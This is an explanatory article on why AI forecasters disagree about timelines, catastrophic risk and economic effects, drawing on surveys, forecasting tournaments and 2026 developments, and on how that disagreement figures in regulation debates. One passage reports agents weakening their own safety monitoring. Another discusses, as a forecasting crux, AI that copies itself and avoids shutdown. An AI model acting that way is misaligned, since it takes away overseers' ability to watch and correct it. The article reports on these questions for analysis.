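# Disagreement among AI forecasters as an argument for delaying or adopting regulation

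## What AI forecasters disagree about

AI forecasters put dates and probabilities on what artificial intelligence will be able to do and what will follow from it. They include AI researchers, economists, employees of the leading AI companies, and "superforecasters", who are generalists with an unusually accurate record on short-range questions, mostly about politics and world events. Their estimates for the same question differ widely, and people debating AI regulation cite this disagreement both as a reason to wait and as a reason to act early.

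AI forecasters disagree about three things that are often lumped together. The first is timelines, or when AI will reach a stated level of ability. The second is catastrophic risk, or how likely AI is to cause mass death or a loss of human control by some date. A forecaster's number for this is called a risk estimate, or "p(doom)" in informal debate, and published estimates run from well under 1% to above 50%. The third is economic effects, meaning growth, jobs and who ends up with the money. A view on one does not settle a view on the others. For example, many economists expect AI to become far more capable within a few years and the economy to grow at much the same rate as before.

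### Timelines

In 2023 Katja Grace and colleagues surveyed 2,778 AI researchers. They first published the results in 2024, and the journal version followed in October 2025. The median (middle) forecast was 2047 for machines that outperform humans at every task and 2116 for the full automation of labour, according to *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a review of the field for the research organisation RAND (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026). In the 2022 survey the medians were 2060 and 2164, so the first date moved 13 years earlier and the second 48 years earlier.

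A more recent source is the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), the Forecasting Research Institute's regular survey of AI scientists, economists, industry staff and policy researchers, along with superforecasters and members of the public. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) covers the April and May 2026 round, which defined artificial general intelligence (AGI) as a commercial system that outperforms 90% of professionals on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. The median expert gave an 80% probability that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that such a system exists. Assuming that happens, the median forecast year was 2050 among experts and 2047 among superforecasters.

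People who quote the date can easily forget that it assumes AGI will arrive this century. If AGI has an 80% chance of arriving this century and, given that it does, a 50% chance of arriving by 2050, then the chance of AGI by 2050 is 40%. The year by which the typical expert gives AGI a 50% chance of arriving is therefore somewhat later than the date in the headline.

By November 2026 some well-known commentators expected much faster progress than the panel did. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, the podcaster Patel (2026) expected AI to match the best human experts in every field by 2030, and possibly as early as 2027. Earlier in the year, Patel had thought superintelligence was at least most of a decade away. Two weeks later, in *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, Patel (2026) brought together Ege Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind, and Daniel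 Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project. Erdil put the chance of a runaway speed-up in AI research over the next three years at 10–20%, while Kokotajlo put it above 50%.

Erdil was the sceptic in that conversation, but only relative to the other participants. Erdil's median date for full automation is 2040, ten years earlier than the LEAP experts' date for AGI and 76 years earlier than the 2023 survey's date for the full automation of labour. The definitions don't match exactly, but that can hardly explain all of the difference.

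The panel's answers also date from the spring. *Quickly, There's No Time* (Mowshowitz, 2026) collects many revised timelines that followed a November report by the independent evaluator METR on the pace of research at Anthropic. It is unclear whether LEAP's experts have changed their forecasts as much. Their earlier views had been fairly stable. Of the 264 experts and superforecasters who rated AI's likely impact by 2040 on a ten-level scale in both 2025 and 2026, 74% gave a second rating within one level of their first.

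### Economic effects

Model-based estimates of AI's effect on the economy already differed widely before anyone surveyed economists in detail. *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026) compares some of them. Daron Acemoglu estimates that AI would add about 0.07 percentage points a year to growth in total factor productivity (output for a given amount of labour and capital). The OECD estimates that it would add 0.4 to 1.3 points a year to labour productivity growth in the countries most exposed to AI.

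Karger and colleagues asked 69 economists, 52 people working in AI companies or AI policy, 38 superforecasters and 401 members of the public for forecasts of the American economy. Each person gave an all-things-considered forecast and a forecast for each of three scenarios of AI progress by 2030. In the "slow" scenario, AI is a capable assistant. In the "rapid" scenario, it surpasses humans at most cognitive and physical tasks.

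The groups' all-things-considered forecasts of economic growth are similar, but their forecasts differ more when they assume rapid AI progress. Every group's median for GDP growth up to 2030 was 2.4% or 2.5% a year, although the economists on average gave a 61% probability to moderate or rapid AI progress. Assuming rapid progress, the median economist expected growth of 3.5% a year in the late 2040s, the median superforecaster 4.0% and the median AI specialist 5.3%. The typical economist's own range ran from 1% to 7%. LEAP's experts lean towards the higher end. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness* reports that their median growth forecast for advanced economies in 2050, again assuming rapid progress, is 5%, with a one-in-ten chance of 10% or more.

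The *Wall Street Journal* surveyed 16 economists about AI and jobs for Furman's *Economists Weigh In on the Future of Work and AI* (2026). Bharat Chandar, one of the 16, broke down the answers in *AI and the Supply and Demand for Labor*. All who answered thought AI would raise productivity, but they disagreed about employment, with five forecasting a net loss, eight no change and two a net gain.

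The split of five, eight and two reflects less disagreement about whether workers are in trouble than it seems to. Chandar was among the five because AI may make people rich enough not to need a job. The question gave no time horizon, and Chandar assumed about fifty years. Chandar also suspects that those who answered "no change" meant a very small or very uncertain change, since literally zero change is close to impossible.

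### How to measure a spread

Disagreement between forecasters is usually summarized by the median and the quartiles, the values that cut off the lowest and highest quarter of answers. The range between the quartiles is called the interquartile range. When Karger and colleagues asked AI specialists how likely the slow scenario was, the interquartile range ran from 16.5% to 60%, so a quarter of the specialists gave a probability below 16.5% and another quarter gave one above 60%.

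The LEAP figures for AGI include two dates, 2039 and 2065, which appear to be the years by which the typical expert sees a 25% and a 75% chance of AGI. If so, they measure how unsure that expert is rather than how much experts disagree, since a panel in perfect agreement could produce the same dates.

The law of total variance separates disagreement among forecasters from each forecaster's own uncertainty. Averaging their probability distributions gives a mixture whose variance equals the average of the individual variances (how unsure each forecaster is) plus the variance of the individual means (how far apart the forecasters are). Suppose one forecaster expects growth of 2% and another expects 6%, each with a standard deviation of one percentage point. The average variance is 1 and the variance of the means is 4, so disagreement accounts for four fifths of the total variance and individual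 uncertainty for one fifth.

The reported range also depends on the method of pooling, which combines several forecasters' probabilities into one distribution. For the same two forecasters, averaging their 10th percentiles and their 90th percentiles gives a range of 2.7% to 5.3%, which contains neither forecaster's central estimate. Averaging their probabilities gives a range of 1.2% to 6.8%, which shows the disagreement. Karger and colleagues use a version of the first method for their main results, because it smooths out noise and may be more accurate, and a version of the second to see who disagrees. With the same answers from the same economists, the top of the range for growth to 2030 under rapid progress rises modestly, from 5.5% with the first method to 6.4% with the second.

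Sarma and colleagues estimate that the framing of a question can shift a timeline by ten to fifteen years, even with the definition held fixed. LEAP also had trouble with question wording. In an early round, the Forecasting Research Institute asked panellists what percentage of the panel would, at the end of 2030, pick "rapid progress" as the best description of the state of AI. The average answer was 23%, which the institute first presented as a 23% chance of rapid progress. A predicted share of the panel is different from a probability, since someone certain that exactly 23 panellists in 100 will choose "rapid" is also certain that most of them won't. The institute changed its report after outside critics pointed this out.

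Jobs forecasts show how the time horizon and a finer answer scale can affect results. Indeed Hiring Lab (2026) asked a panel of economists how AI would affect American employment over the next year only. Of the panel, 52% expected at least a mild drag, 35% a gain, and 13% no effect. In the *Wall Street Journal* survey, "no change" was the most common answer. The panels also differed, so we can't tell how much of the contrast comes from the wording of the questions. But an economist who expects a tiny loss could reasonably pick "mild drag" on one form and "no change" on the other.

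Survey averages also depend on who answers. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) surveyed 111 AI experts, who rated statements from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). On "catastrophic risks from advanced AI are generally overstated", safety researchers averaged 1.57, academics 3.27 and people in industry 3.57. The overall mean of 3.13 is near the neutral point mostly because two thirds of the sample were academics and only about one in eleven was a safety researcher. An equal mix of academics and safety researchers would have averaged about 2.4, and the main finding would have been that experts disagree with the statement. Most of the safety researchers also came through a single fellowship programme.

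The choice of respondents matters less for forecasts about the economy. Karger and colleagues found that differences between their groups were small compared with differences within them, so replacing some economists with superforecasters would not change the results much. One weakness of their sample is that only about 3% of the experts they contacted completed the survey.

### Definitions, facts, causal models, values

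People who give different numbers may be disagreeing about quite different sorts of thing, and more evidence helps with only some of them.

Disagreements caused by different definitions are the easiest to clear up. If a legislator quotes 2047 and a colleague quotes 2116, they will seem to be 69 years apart on when "human-level AI" will arrive. But both dates come from the same survey, and the two may not disagree at all. The later date is for full automation of labour, which requires businesses to put the machines to work, and that can take far longer than building them. Definitions don't explain all the disagreement, however. Sarma and colleagues observe that people with similar training, in the same organisations and looking at the same data, still reach very different conclusions.

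AI forecasters disagree about some facts, including what AI has already done. Erik Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen found that employment of American workers aged 22 to 25 in the occupations most exposed to AI fell by 13% relative to other workers after generative AI spread. Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard found a similar decline in Danish data, but it was not strongly linked to whether a firm had adopted AI, which suggests some other cause. Better data could, in principle, settle this disagreement.

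Erdil and Kokotajlo can both see how good current systems are, but they disagree about a causal model. They differ on whether better AI, working with a fixed stock of chips and data, can improve AI research enough to produce still better AI, and whether this can repeat for many rounds before it stalls. Lambert (2026), in *I expect rapid progress but not towards general superintelligence*, expects models to become superhuman engineers within a few years and experiments to get much easier, but does not expect the resulting models to be dramatically different in nature.

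Economists also disagree about AI's effects on jobs and growth. *The AI Labor Debate*, by Tawil, reduces the argument over jobs to two questions: how fast AI will improve and spread, and how much new work it will create. Tom Cunningham has argued that disagreement about the economy is mainly disagreement about how capable AI will get. But in the survey by Karger and colleagues, most of the variation in economists' long-run forecasts came from different beliefs about what very capable AI would do to an economy, and less from beliefs about how soon it would exist. If that is right, economists who agreed on timelines could still disagree about growth.

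The remaining kind of disagreement is about values. Field asked respondents when humanity should build AGI, with options from "never" to "as fast as possible". Safety researchers mostly chose "eventually, but not soon", while people in industry were more divided. A forecast can't determine when to build AGI, because two people with the same risk estimate may disagree about how much risk is worth taking for cures or wealth. But values and beliefs are correlated in practice. Respondents who wanted AGI soon tended to agree that people can always switch off an AI that behaves badly (3.4 on the five-point scale), while those who thought it should never be built tended to disagree (1.8). It is hard to tell from a survey whether the values or the beliefs came first.

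### Conditional forecasts

A conditional forecast is a prediction that depends on a stated assumption. Many disputes over regulation go wrong because one side quotes the predicted number without the assumption it depends on.

Suppose a forecaster thinks AI has a 5% chance of causing a catastrophe without regulation and no chance with it. If she is 80% sure that governments will regulate AI, her overall estimate is 0.8 × 0% + 0.2 × 5% = 1%. That estimate is low only because she expects regulation, so a politician would be wrong to cite it as evidence that regulation is unnecessary. The relevant figure for policy is the five-point difference between her estimates with and without regulation.

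In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026), which covers the LEAP round of May and June 2026, some panellists doubted that an AI catastrophe would ever kill a tenth of humanity because they expected smaller disasters to trigger protective rules first. In the same round, the median expert gave a 50% chance that the United States, Britain or the European Union would restrict the release of an AI system on safety grounds by 2030. So some of the panel's low risk estimates very likely assume regulation. The published figures don't show how much regulation they assume, because they are conditional on the pace of AI progress and each panellist had to guess what governments would do. The median expert's estimate of the risk by 2100 is 2% if progress is slow and 10% if it is rapid.

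The alarming forecasts also rest on assumptions about whether AI development slows. When Patel introduced Kokotajlo as someone who thinks AI is likely to kill everyone within a few years, Kokotajlo corrected him, saying that humans will probably lose control unless somebody substantially slows the AI companies down. In Patel (2026), *Paul Christiano*, the AI safety researcher Christiano gives a one-in-three chance of superintelligence able to overthrow the government within a year, "absent any slowing down". Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dwarkesh Patel’s November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano*, summarises Christiano's risk estimate as a 50% chance of disaster if developers press ahead as fast as they can. The gap between that 50% and the 1% of a forecaster who expects regulation doesn't measure disagreement, because the two estimates are answers to different questions, and the forecasters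 might agree on both.

Sarma and colleagues recommend that forecasters work with conditional questions from the start, because a decision-maker can learn little from an unconditional estimate of 20% about whether any action would change it. Even conditional questions need careful wording. Asked for the risk "if no regulation passes", a forecaster may reason that governments would have acted after any serious scare, so a world without regulation is probably one without scares, and lower her estimate. Her answer is correct but useless for deciding whether to regulate. The question has to be what would happen if governments did not regulate, whatever the warning signs.

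## Why the estimates have not converged

People who want to wait until AI forecasters agree assume that argument, new evidence or time will bring their estimates together. The Forecasting Research Institute tested the effect of argument in 2022 and 2023, and some of the 2022 forecasts can now be checked against outcomes, so we can also see the effect of new evidence. Neither argument nor evidence did much to change estimates of the risk of catastrophe.

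### The persuasion tournament of 2022

The institute's Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament ran from June to October 2022 with 169 participants. Williams, who co-wrote one of the institute's posts on the results, counts 89 superforecasters and 80 experts. Participants estimated how likely AI and other threats were to cause human extinction (fewer than 5,000 survivors) or a catastrophe (more than a tenth of humanity dead within five years) by 2030, 2050 and 2100.

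In an interview published by Rodriguez and Harris (2024), *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks*, the institute's research director explained the four stages. Participants first made forecasts without seeing anyone else's. Then they joined teams made up of either superforecasters or experts. The organisers next merged these teams, so that superforecasters and experts had to argue with each other, and finally showed each team what the other teams had concluded. At every stage people could revise their forecasts and had to explain them in writing.

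Rewarding accuracy was harder, because nobody can check a forecast for 2100 in time to pay the forecaster. For long-range questions the institute used "reciprocal scoring", which rewarded participants for accurately predicting the forecasts of the other experts and superforecasters. The theory is that when nobody knows the answer, the best way to predict what other careful people will say is to follow the evidence. The institute also paid cash prizes to participants whose teammates voted their explanations the most useful.

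Hadshar reports in another of the institute's posts that, by the end, the median superforecaster gave AI a 0.38% chance of causing human extinction by 2100, and the median AI expert gave it 3%. For a catastrophe, the figures were 2.13% and 12%. In the private first round, the extinction medians had been 0.5% and 6%. The extinction gap shrank from 5.5 to 2.6 percentage points, but the experts' median was still about eight times the superforecasters', down from twelve. Karger puts little weight even on this narrowing, because news about AI safety during those months may have calmed the experts, and the statistical test behind the change treats the forecasts as independent of one another.

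The economist Robert Aumann proved in 1976 that two ideally rational people must give the same estimate if they start from the same prior beliefs and their current estimates are common knowledge between them. In *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) suggest that the forecasters' estimates stayed apart because participants were looking for evidence to confirm what they already thought, with little fear of embarrassment because nobody will score the long-range forecasts for decades. In support, they note that the people most worried about AI made extreme long-range forecasts but unremarkable short-range ones, and overestimated how worried everyone else was. The pattern in the forecasts is weak evidence, because someone who sincerely expects AI to improve steadily and then very suddenly would make similar forecasts, but the misjudgment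 of other people's views is harder to explain away.

Some participants blamed the format. In the comments on the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*, one recalled that feedback often took more than a week, by which time the details were no longer fresh, and another doubted that comment threads suited such complicated subjects. A third commenter noted that 51% of the experts dropped out, compared with 19% of the superforecasters, so the experts who stayed were probably not typical.

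Some of the spread may also come from how people handle small probabilities. The institute asked several hundred members of the public how likely AI was to cause human extinction by 2100, and their median estimate was 2%. It then showed the same people a list of rare events with their true probabilities, and the median fell to one in 30 million. Karger said in 2024 that nobody had yet tried this on the superforecasters or the experts.

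Agreement about timelines would not have closed the gap either. After the tournament, the institute asked participants to assume that AGI would arrive by 2070. Among those who answered, the superforecasters' median estimate for extinction by 2100 rose from 0.225% to 1% and the experts' rose from 2% to 6%, so the gap between the groups widened from about 1.8 to 5 percentage points.

A regulator who had waited from June 2022 for this debate to be resolved would still have had two estimates eight times apart in October.

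### The adversarial collaboration of 2023

In April and May 2023 the Forecasting Research Institute tried again with fewer people and more direct discussion. For *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, it recruited 11 sceptics, nine of them superforecasters, and 11 "concerned" experts. Staff of the project's funder, Open Philanthropy, and members of the effective altruism community had recommended the concerned group. Over eight weeks the participants read, wrote forecasts and argued online and by video call. The median sceptic put in 80 hours and the median concerned participant 31. The estimates changed very little. Misunderstanding doesn't explain this, because each side could summarise the other's arguments well.

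The sceptics' median probability of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100, meaning extinction or a collapse from which humanity does not recover, rose from 0.10% to 0.12%. The concerned group's median fell from 25% to 20%. Three of the six concerned participants who lowered their estimates did so because policymakers and the public had begun to pay more attention to AI risk after the release of GPT-4. These three expected other people to act, so their lower estimates are not an argument against acting.

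The participants' main task was to find cruxes, meaning questions with an answer by 2030 that would change someone's mind about the risk by 2100. The effect of a crux is limited because a forecaster's current estimate must equal the average of the estimates she would hold after each possible answer, weighted by how likely she thinks each answer is. In one of the institute's examples, a concerned participant puts the risk at 25% and thinks some event has a 20% chance of happening. If it happens, she drops to 6.2%, and if it doesn't, she rises to 29.7% (0.2 × 6.2% + 0.8 × 29.7% = 25%). She will most likely end up slightly more worried. The institute rates such a question as 5–10% as informative as knowing for certain whether the catastrophe will happen, and at least half the participants on each side had a question that informative.

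One of the best cruxes for both sides was whether METR or a similar evaluator would find by 2030 that AI systems can copy themselves, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. Karger told Rodriguez and Harris that the sceptics gave this about a 1% chance, and that it would raise their estimate of the risk from 0.1% to 1%. The sceptics' estimate would therefore barely change if no evaluator found such abilities, and would still be far below the concerned group's if one did, since that group would become more worried as well. The institute calculated that learning the answer would on average shrink the gap between the typical sceptic and the typical concerned participant from 22.7 percentage points to 21.5.

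The gap remained even though both groups expected very capable AI. The median sceptic gave a 90% chance, and the median concerned participant 88%, that AI would outperform humans in more than 95% of economically relevant kinds of mental work by 2100. They disagreed about what would follow. The sceptics started from the assumption that the world usually changes slowly, and the concerned group from the observation that less intelligent species often go extinct when a more intelligent one arrives. The median concerned participant expected AI to displace humans as the main force shaping the future by 2045, while the median sceptic expected this in 2450.

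Most of the gap disappeared when the institute asked about the next thousand years and a wider set of harms, including extinction, the loss of half the population and very low human well-being. The sceptics' median was 30% and the concerned group's 40%. It is hard to say how much of the agreement comes from the longer period and how much from the wider set of harms, but the answers suggest that many of these sceptics see a serious but distant danger. Someone with that view may have good reasons to postpone regulation, but has little reason to expect that waiting will show the danger to be imaginary. Several sceptics also thought their own estimates were worryingly high, and one called a 1% risk high.

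### How the short-range forecasts turned out

By mid-2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had answers. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* shows that both groups had underestimated AI progress, the superforecasters by more. The table gives the probability each group had assigned to what happened.

| What happened | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
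| Score reached on MATH (competition mathematics) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU (exam questions in 57 subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY (questions on long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad, July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

Someone who trusted the two groups equally on AI progress before the olympiad should have favoured the experts afterwards by odds of nearly four to one (8.6 divided by 2.3). The other three results also favour the experts, but they add less evidence than they seem to, because a forecaster who expects slow progress will probably be wrong about all four.

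The experts did worse than the superforecasters on climate technology. They expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $3.50 a kilogram in 2024, the superforecasters expected $4.50, and the actual price was $7.50. Across all 38 questions, the two groups were about equally accurate. Individual forecasters in both groups were no more accurate than two simple rules, one that predicts no change and one that extends the current trend.

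The institute compared participants' accuracy on these questions with their estimates of long-term risk, and the correlations were all close to zero, so accuracy didn't help decide whose risk estimates to believe. Karger had suggested a reason in the 2024 interview. Worried and unworried participants made surprisingly similar short-range forecasts, and an exponential curve is hard to tell from a flat line near its start. If two camps predict much the same thing for 2024, the events of that year can't be used to tell which camp is right about long-term risk.

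The superforecasters with the best reciprocal scores, which measure how well people predict other people's forecasts, gave a median of 0.088% for extinction from AI by 2100. The AI experts with the best scores gave 0.24%. Both figures are far below their groups' medians. Hadshar warns against reading much into this. The superforecasters' advantage in reciprocal scores came mainly from predicting other superforecasters, who belong to a small community and have discussed forecasts with each other at length. The top group of AI experts had only five people.

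People can dispute the answer to a forecasting question even after it has resolved. ForecastBench tests how accurately AI systems forecast, using superforecasters' 2024 results as the human benchmark. *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench*, by Good Judgment, a forecasting firm that works with superforecasters, quotes an earlier survey in which the median superforecaster expected AI to beat that benchmark by 2028 and the median expert by 2030. In 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that the best systems had roughly matched the benchmark. Good Judgment disagrees. Its *Not So Fast* reports that language models have not matched its forecasters in client work, though the sample was small. The firm sells human forecasts, so it has an interest in the answer.

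The next large batch of tournament questions resolves in 2030. One of them is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will affirm by then that AGI exists, which superforecasters gave a 1% chance and experts 9%. Track records won't identify the more accurate group until at least then, and even a group that clearly did better at forecasting AI progress by 2030 might not be the better judge of risk in 2100.

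### The questions that divide forecasters

In the RAND review, Sarma and colleagues trace the spread of timelines to three cruxes and describe what evidence would settle each.

One source of disagreement is whether more computing power and data, applied to roughly the present designs, will be enough to produce AGI. People who think so point out that models have improved predictably as developers increased both over several orders of magnitude. Doubters such as the AI researcher Yann LeCun argue that language models have no internal model of the world and can't plan. Developers may also run out of good human-written text between 2026 and 2032. The best evidence would come from testing whether models that cost $10 billion or more to train can handle kinds of problems that are new to them.

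Forecasters disagree about diffusion, or how fast highly capable AI would spread through the economy. The disagreement is hard to settle because both sides can explain the same early evidence. Forecasters who expect slow change aren't surprised that AI has had little effect on productivity statistics, while those who expect fast change reply that electricity also took decades to show up in them. People's own reports of whether AI helps them are unreliable too. In a 2025 METR trial, experienced programmers were 19% slower with the AI tools of the time but believed they were 20% faster.

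Forecasters disagree about takeoff, meaning how quickly AI will improve once it can do AI research itself. The most useful figure would be the share of AI research that AI already does, but AI companies keep the best data on this private. Even if that share is rising, progress may not be speeding up, because researchers might only need more help to keep up the same pace.

In *Why They Disagree*, first posted in December 2025 and revised in September 2026, Koçak, Puranam and Truong used several language models to break down what guests on the Lex Fridman podcast had said about AI into chains of premises. They paired each optimistic conclusion about existential risk with each pessimistic one from a different speaker, which gave 9,182 pairs. Where the conclusions conflicted, the models looked for the root disagreements, those that would remain even if the speakers settled the others.

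On average, 40.1% of the roots of disagreement were causal claims and 25.7% were forecasts. Facts about the present made up 38.6% of the premises but 19.0% of the roots, and values made up 11.1% of the roots. LeCun and the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy, for example, both think human extinction would be unacceptable, but they disagree about whether AI will improve gradually enough for safety measures to keep up and whether people could recover from a serious failure.

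Podcast guests are not a random sample of experts, and speakers often leave their values unstated. Koçak and colleagues had the models fill in unstated premises that an argument needs, which helps only as far as the additions are correct. Still, the result fits the 2023 collaboration, where both sides also spent most of their effort on what would happen and why. Koçak and colleagues conclude that research and critical tests can narrow disputes about causes, and that forecasts can be updated as evidence comes in. That is more hopeful than what the 2023 participants found when they looked for such tests. Whether humanity could recover from losing control of AI is a question about cause and effect, but nobody can test it by experiment.

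### What the results of 2026 settled

AI's results in mathematics have answered part of the scaling question. In a 2025 LEAP survey that Sarma and colleagues cite, a quarter of the experts put the chance that AI would solve a Millennium Prize Problem (one of seven famous mathematical problems) by 2040 at 81% or more, and another quarter put it at 30% or less. In November 2026, fourteen years before the deadline, a proof made with AI settled the Riemann hypothesis, one of the seven, and ended that disagreement. It is now hard to argue that AI can't solve problems that are new to it. The proof doesn't show that scaling was enough, because developers have changed how they train models as well as how much computing power they use.

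Evidence on takeoff is more mixed. Sarma and colleagues, whose evidence ends in February 2026, reported that the length of tasks AI can complete on its own had been doubling about every seven months, perhaps faster recently. By November, METR's *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* had put the doubling time at about 3.6 months. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, probably mostly because AI was helping with the research. However, Google DeepMind had found no significant speed-up in its own progress, as Decrypt reported in *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (October 2026), although AI was writing most of its production code. Anthropic redacted most of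 the evidence METR found most informative, so outside forecasters can't easily check who is right. Three weeks after METR's assessment, Erdil and Kokotajlo still disagreed widely about the chance of a runaway speed-up.

The diffusion question is about as open as it was. In *The AI Boom's Two Engines* (November 2026), Furman called the signs of productivity gains from AI "debatable and not large", which is roughly what both sides expected.

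Sceptics in 2023 wanted real demonstrations of dangerous behaviour rather than theory, and some appeared in 2026. ABC News reported in *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (October 2026) that agents had taken routine instructions as permission to weaken the company's safety monitoring. That is well short of an AI system that can copy itself, acquire resources and avoid shutdown, so it doesn't resolve the 2023 crux.

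Evidence can also shift every forecast without reducing disagreement. If an impressive result leads every forecaster to move their AGI date five years earlier, the median moves five years earlier too, but the spread stays the same.

### The example of climate sensitivity

Climate scientists have spent more than forty years trying to narrow their estimates of climate sensitivity, which is how much the planet would eventually warm if the carbon dioxide in the atmosphere doubled. In 1979 a US National Academy of Sciences panel led by the meteorologist Jule Charney estimated it at 1.5 to 4.5°C. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) raised the lower end to 2°C in 2007, but returned to 1.5 to 4.5°C in 2013. The IPCC did not narrow the range substantially until 2021, when it estimated 2.5 to 4°C.

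By 2013 scientists had much better evidence for the same range. They narrowed it in 2021 by combining separate kinds of evidence, including measured warming since the nineteenth century, traces of ancient climates and studies of how clouds behave. The latest computer models alone would not have narrowed it, since they disagreed more than the previous generation had. Governments adopted the UN climate convention in 1992 and the Paris Agreement in 2015, while the range was still as wide as in 1979.

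AI forecasters get some kinds of evidence much faster than climate scientists do. Forecasts on the Millennium Prize question varied widely, and about a year later it had an answer. But climate sensitivity is a property of the planet that barely changes while people measure it, whereas the risk from AI depends on what developers and governments do, and they respond to forecasts. Sarma and colleagues make a similar point about timelines, arguing that optimistic forecasts attract money and talent that may speed AI up. If estimates of AI risk one day fall and converge, that may be because the danger was exaggerated or because people dealt with it, and the estimates alone won't be enough to tell which.

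*NeurIPS should lead scientific consensus on AI policy* (2025) argues for seeking agreement on how to measure AI and how to reduce uncertainty, even among experts who disagree about fundamentals. For example, experts dispute the size of the risk from openly released AI models, but they broadly agree on judging it by how much an open model adds to existing risks. Climate scientists had a similar agreement from the start, because they were all estimating the same quantity in 1979 and in 2021. Many AI forecasters still use different definitions of AGI.

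## How the disagreement is cited in policy debates

People arguing over AI policy seldom cite the spread of forecasts. More often they say that nobody knows what AI will do, or that there is little evidence of harm so far. Opponents of a rule may also argue that it would cost too much or help China, but those arguments don't depend on whether forecasters disagree. A few speakers have cited disagreement among experts, some as a reason to regulate and others as a reason to wait.

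### The "We Must Act Now" statement

On 13 July 2026 more than 200 economists and AI researchers, including 16 Nobel laureates, published a short statement called "We Must Act Now". They wrote that AI may become radically more powerful within ten years, and that this could transform the economy more than the Industrial Revolution did, in much less time. They said it could bring large-scale job losses as well as major gains in living standards. They concluded that economists, policymakers and technology leaders must act now to understand these changes and to build "incentives, guardrails, and institutions" that steer AI towards complementing humans. Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *We Must Act Now* (2026) lists the economists Erik Brynjolfsson, Ajay Agrawal, Anton Korinek and Tom Cunningham as the organisers.

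Two days later the list was approaching 2,000 names. Axios' *Top economists issue warning on AI's implications* (2026) noted that the list included Paul Krugman from the left and Niall Ferguson and Tyler Cowen from the right. The signatories held very different forecasts. Acemoglu, whose estimate of AI's effect on productivity growth is among the lowest, signed a statement co-organised by Brynjolfsson, who had earlier found many of Acemoglu's projections puzzling. Acemoglu has become more worried since making that estimate. The Next Web's *200 economists just admitted they can't see* reported that he still doubts AI will move as fast as its boosters claim, but that recent breakthroughs had rattled him. He told Guggenheim (2026), in *AI's Economic Reckoning*, that AI would probably displace 10% of jobs within a decade.

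People who disagree about the future of AI can agree that governments should prepare for it, though it is less clear how much they agreed on. Axios attributed the broad support to a text that the organisers had kept "tight and vague". Every prediction in it contains "may" or "could", so someone who thinks a transformation has a one-in-twenty chance could accept the text as easily as someone who thinks it nearly certain.

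Several signatories used uncertainty as an argument in comments published with the statement, though the statement itself doesn't. Michael Spence, a Nobel laureate, said that the scale and speed of AI's advance, together with great uncertainty about the size and timing of its effects, called for an "all hands on deck" approach. Korinek said that societies had decades to adapt to steam, to electricity and to computers, but might have only a few years to adapt to AI, and that "waiting for certainty means arriving too late".

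The most widely quoted comment was "We are driving in the fog", followed by the remark that it is extraordinarily hard to anticipate what will happen next. Lichtenberg (2026), in *We are driving in the fog*, attributed it to Korinek, but the organisers' release and The Next Web both attribute it to Cunningham, a researcher at METR. Cunningham made a more modest case for further research, through a coordinated effort "to bring clarity to a confusing situation", while Korinek wanted institutions in place before the research could be finished.

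Korinek's version depends on a forecast that people will have only a few years to adapt. Buie-Moltz (2026), in *UVA Darden Professor Helps Organize National Statement on AI and the Economy*, reports that Korinek is on leave from the University of Virginia to run Anthropic's research on the economics of transformative AI. That gives him a close view of the technology and an employer with a stake in how governments treat it.

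Economists also disagree about how to measure what AI is already doing. Lichtenberg reports that Torsten Slok, chief economist of the investment firm Apollo, who did not sign the statement, compared five measures of how "exposed" a job is to AI. Two use records of what workers do with Claude and Microsoft Copilot. The others use expert judgments of which skills AI could replace, ChatGPT's own ratings of its usefulness, and mentions of AI skills in job advertisements. The five differ most on telemarketers, tax preparers and writers, who are among the workers people worry about most.

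### Noah Smith, John Cochrane and Brad DeLong reply

The economics blogger Noah Smith refused to sign the "We Must Act Now" statement and explained why in an essay two days after it. *Why I Didn't Sign the "We Must Act Now" Statement (Yet)* (DeLong, 2026) republished the essay with comments. Smith's first complaint was that the signatories had not said which actions they wanted, so anyone who signed might later seem to have endorsed policies they had never seen. The only hint of a policy was the word "steer", and Smith thought steering AI was a bad idea.

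Smith argued against steering AI because inventors can't tell in advance whether a technology will replace workers or make them more valuable. James Watt could not have listed the uses of steam power in 1765. Geoffrey Hinton, one of the inventors of modern AI, predicted the end of human radiologists within a few years, but hiring and pay for radiologists then boomed. A panel of experts told to favour the kinds of AI that help workers would therefore hand out rewards and punishments more or less at random. Smith concluded that inaction might be the right economic policy, but he made an exception for security, where he thinks AI is a severe threat and governments must act.

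Smith also cited employment rates for Americans aged 20 to 24 and 25 to 54, which were about the same as before ChatGPT came out. Brynjolfsson's dashboard, which uses payroll records for 4.6 million workers, shows employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in AI-exposed occupations shrinking by more than 4% a year. Both can be true, because a graduate who can't find work as a programmer and takes a job in a shop lowers the dashboard's figure without changing the employment rate. Smith's data are therefore good evidence that AI has not caused mass unemployment among the young, but weaker evidence that it hasn't harmed them.

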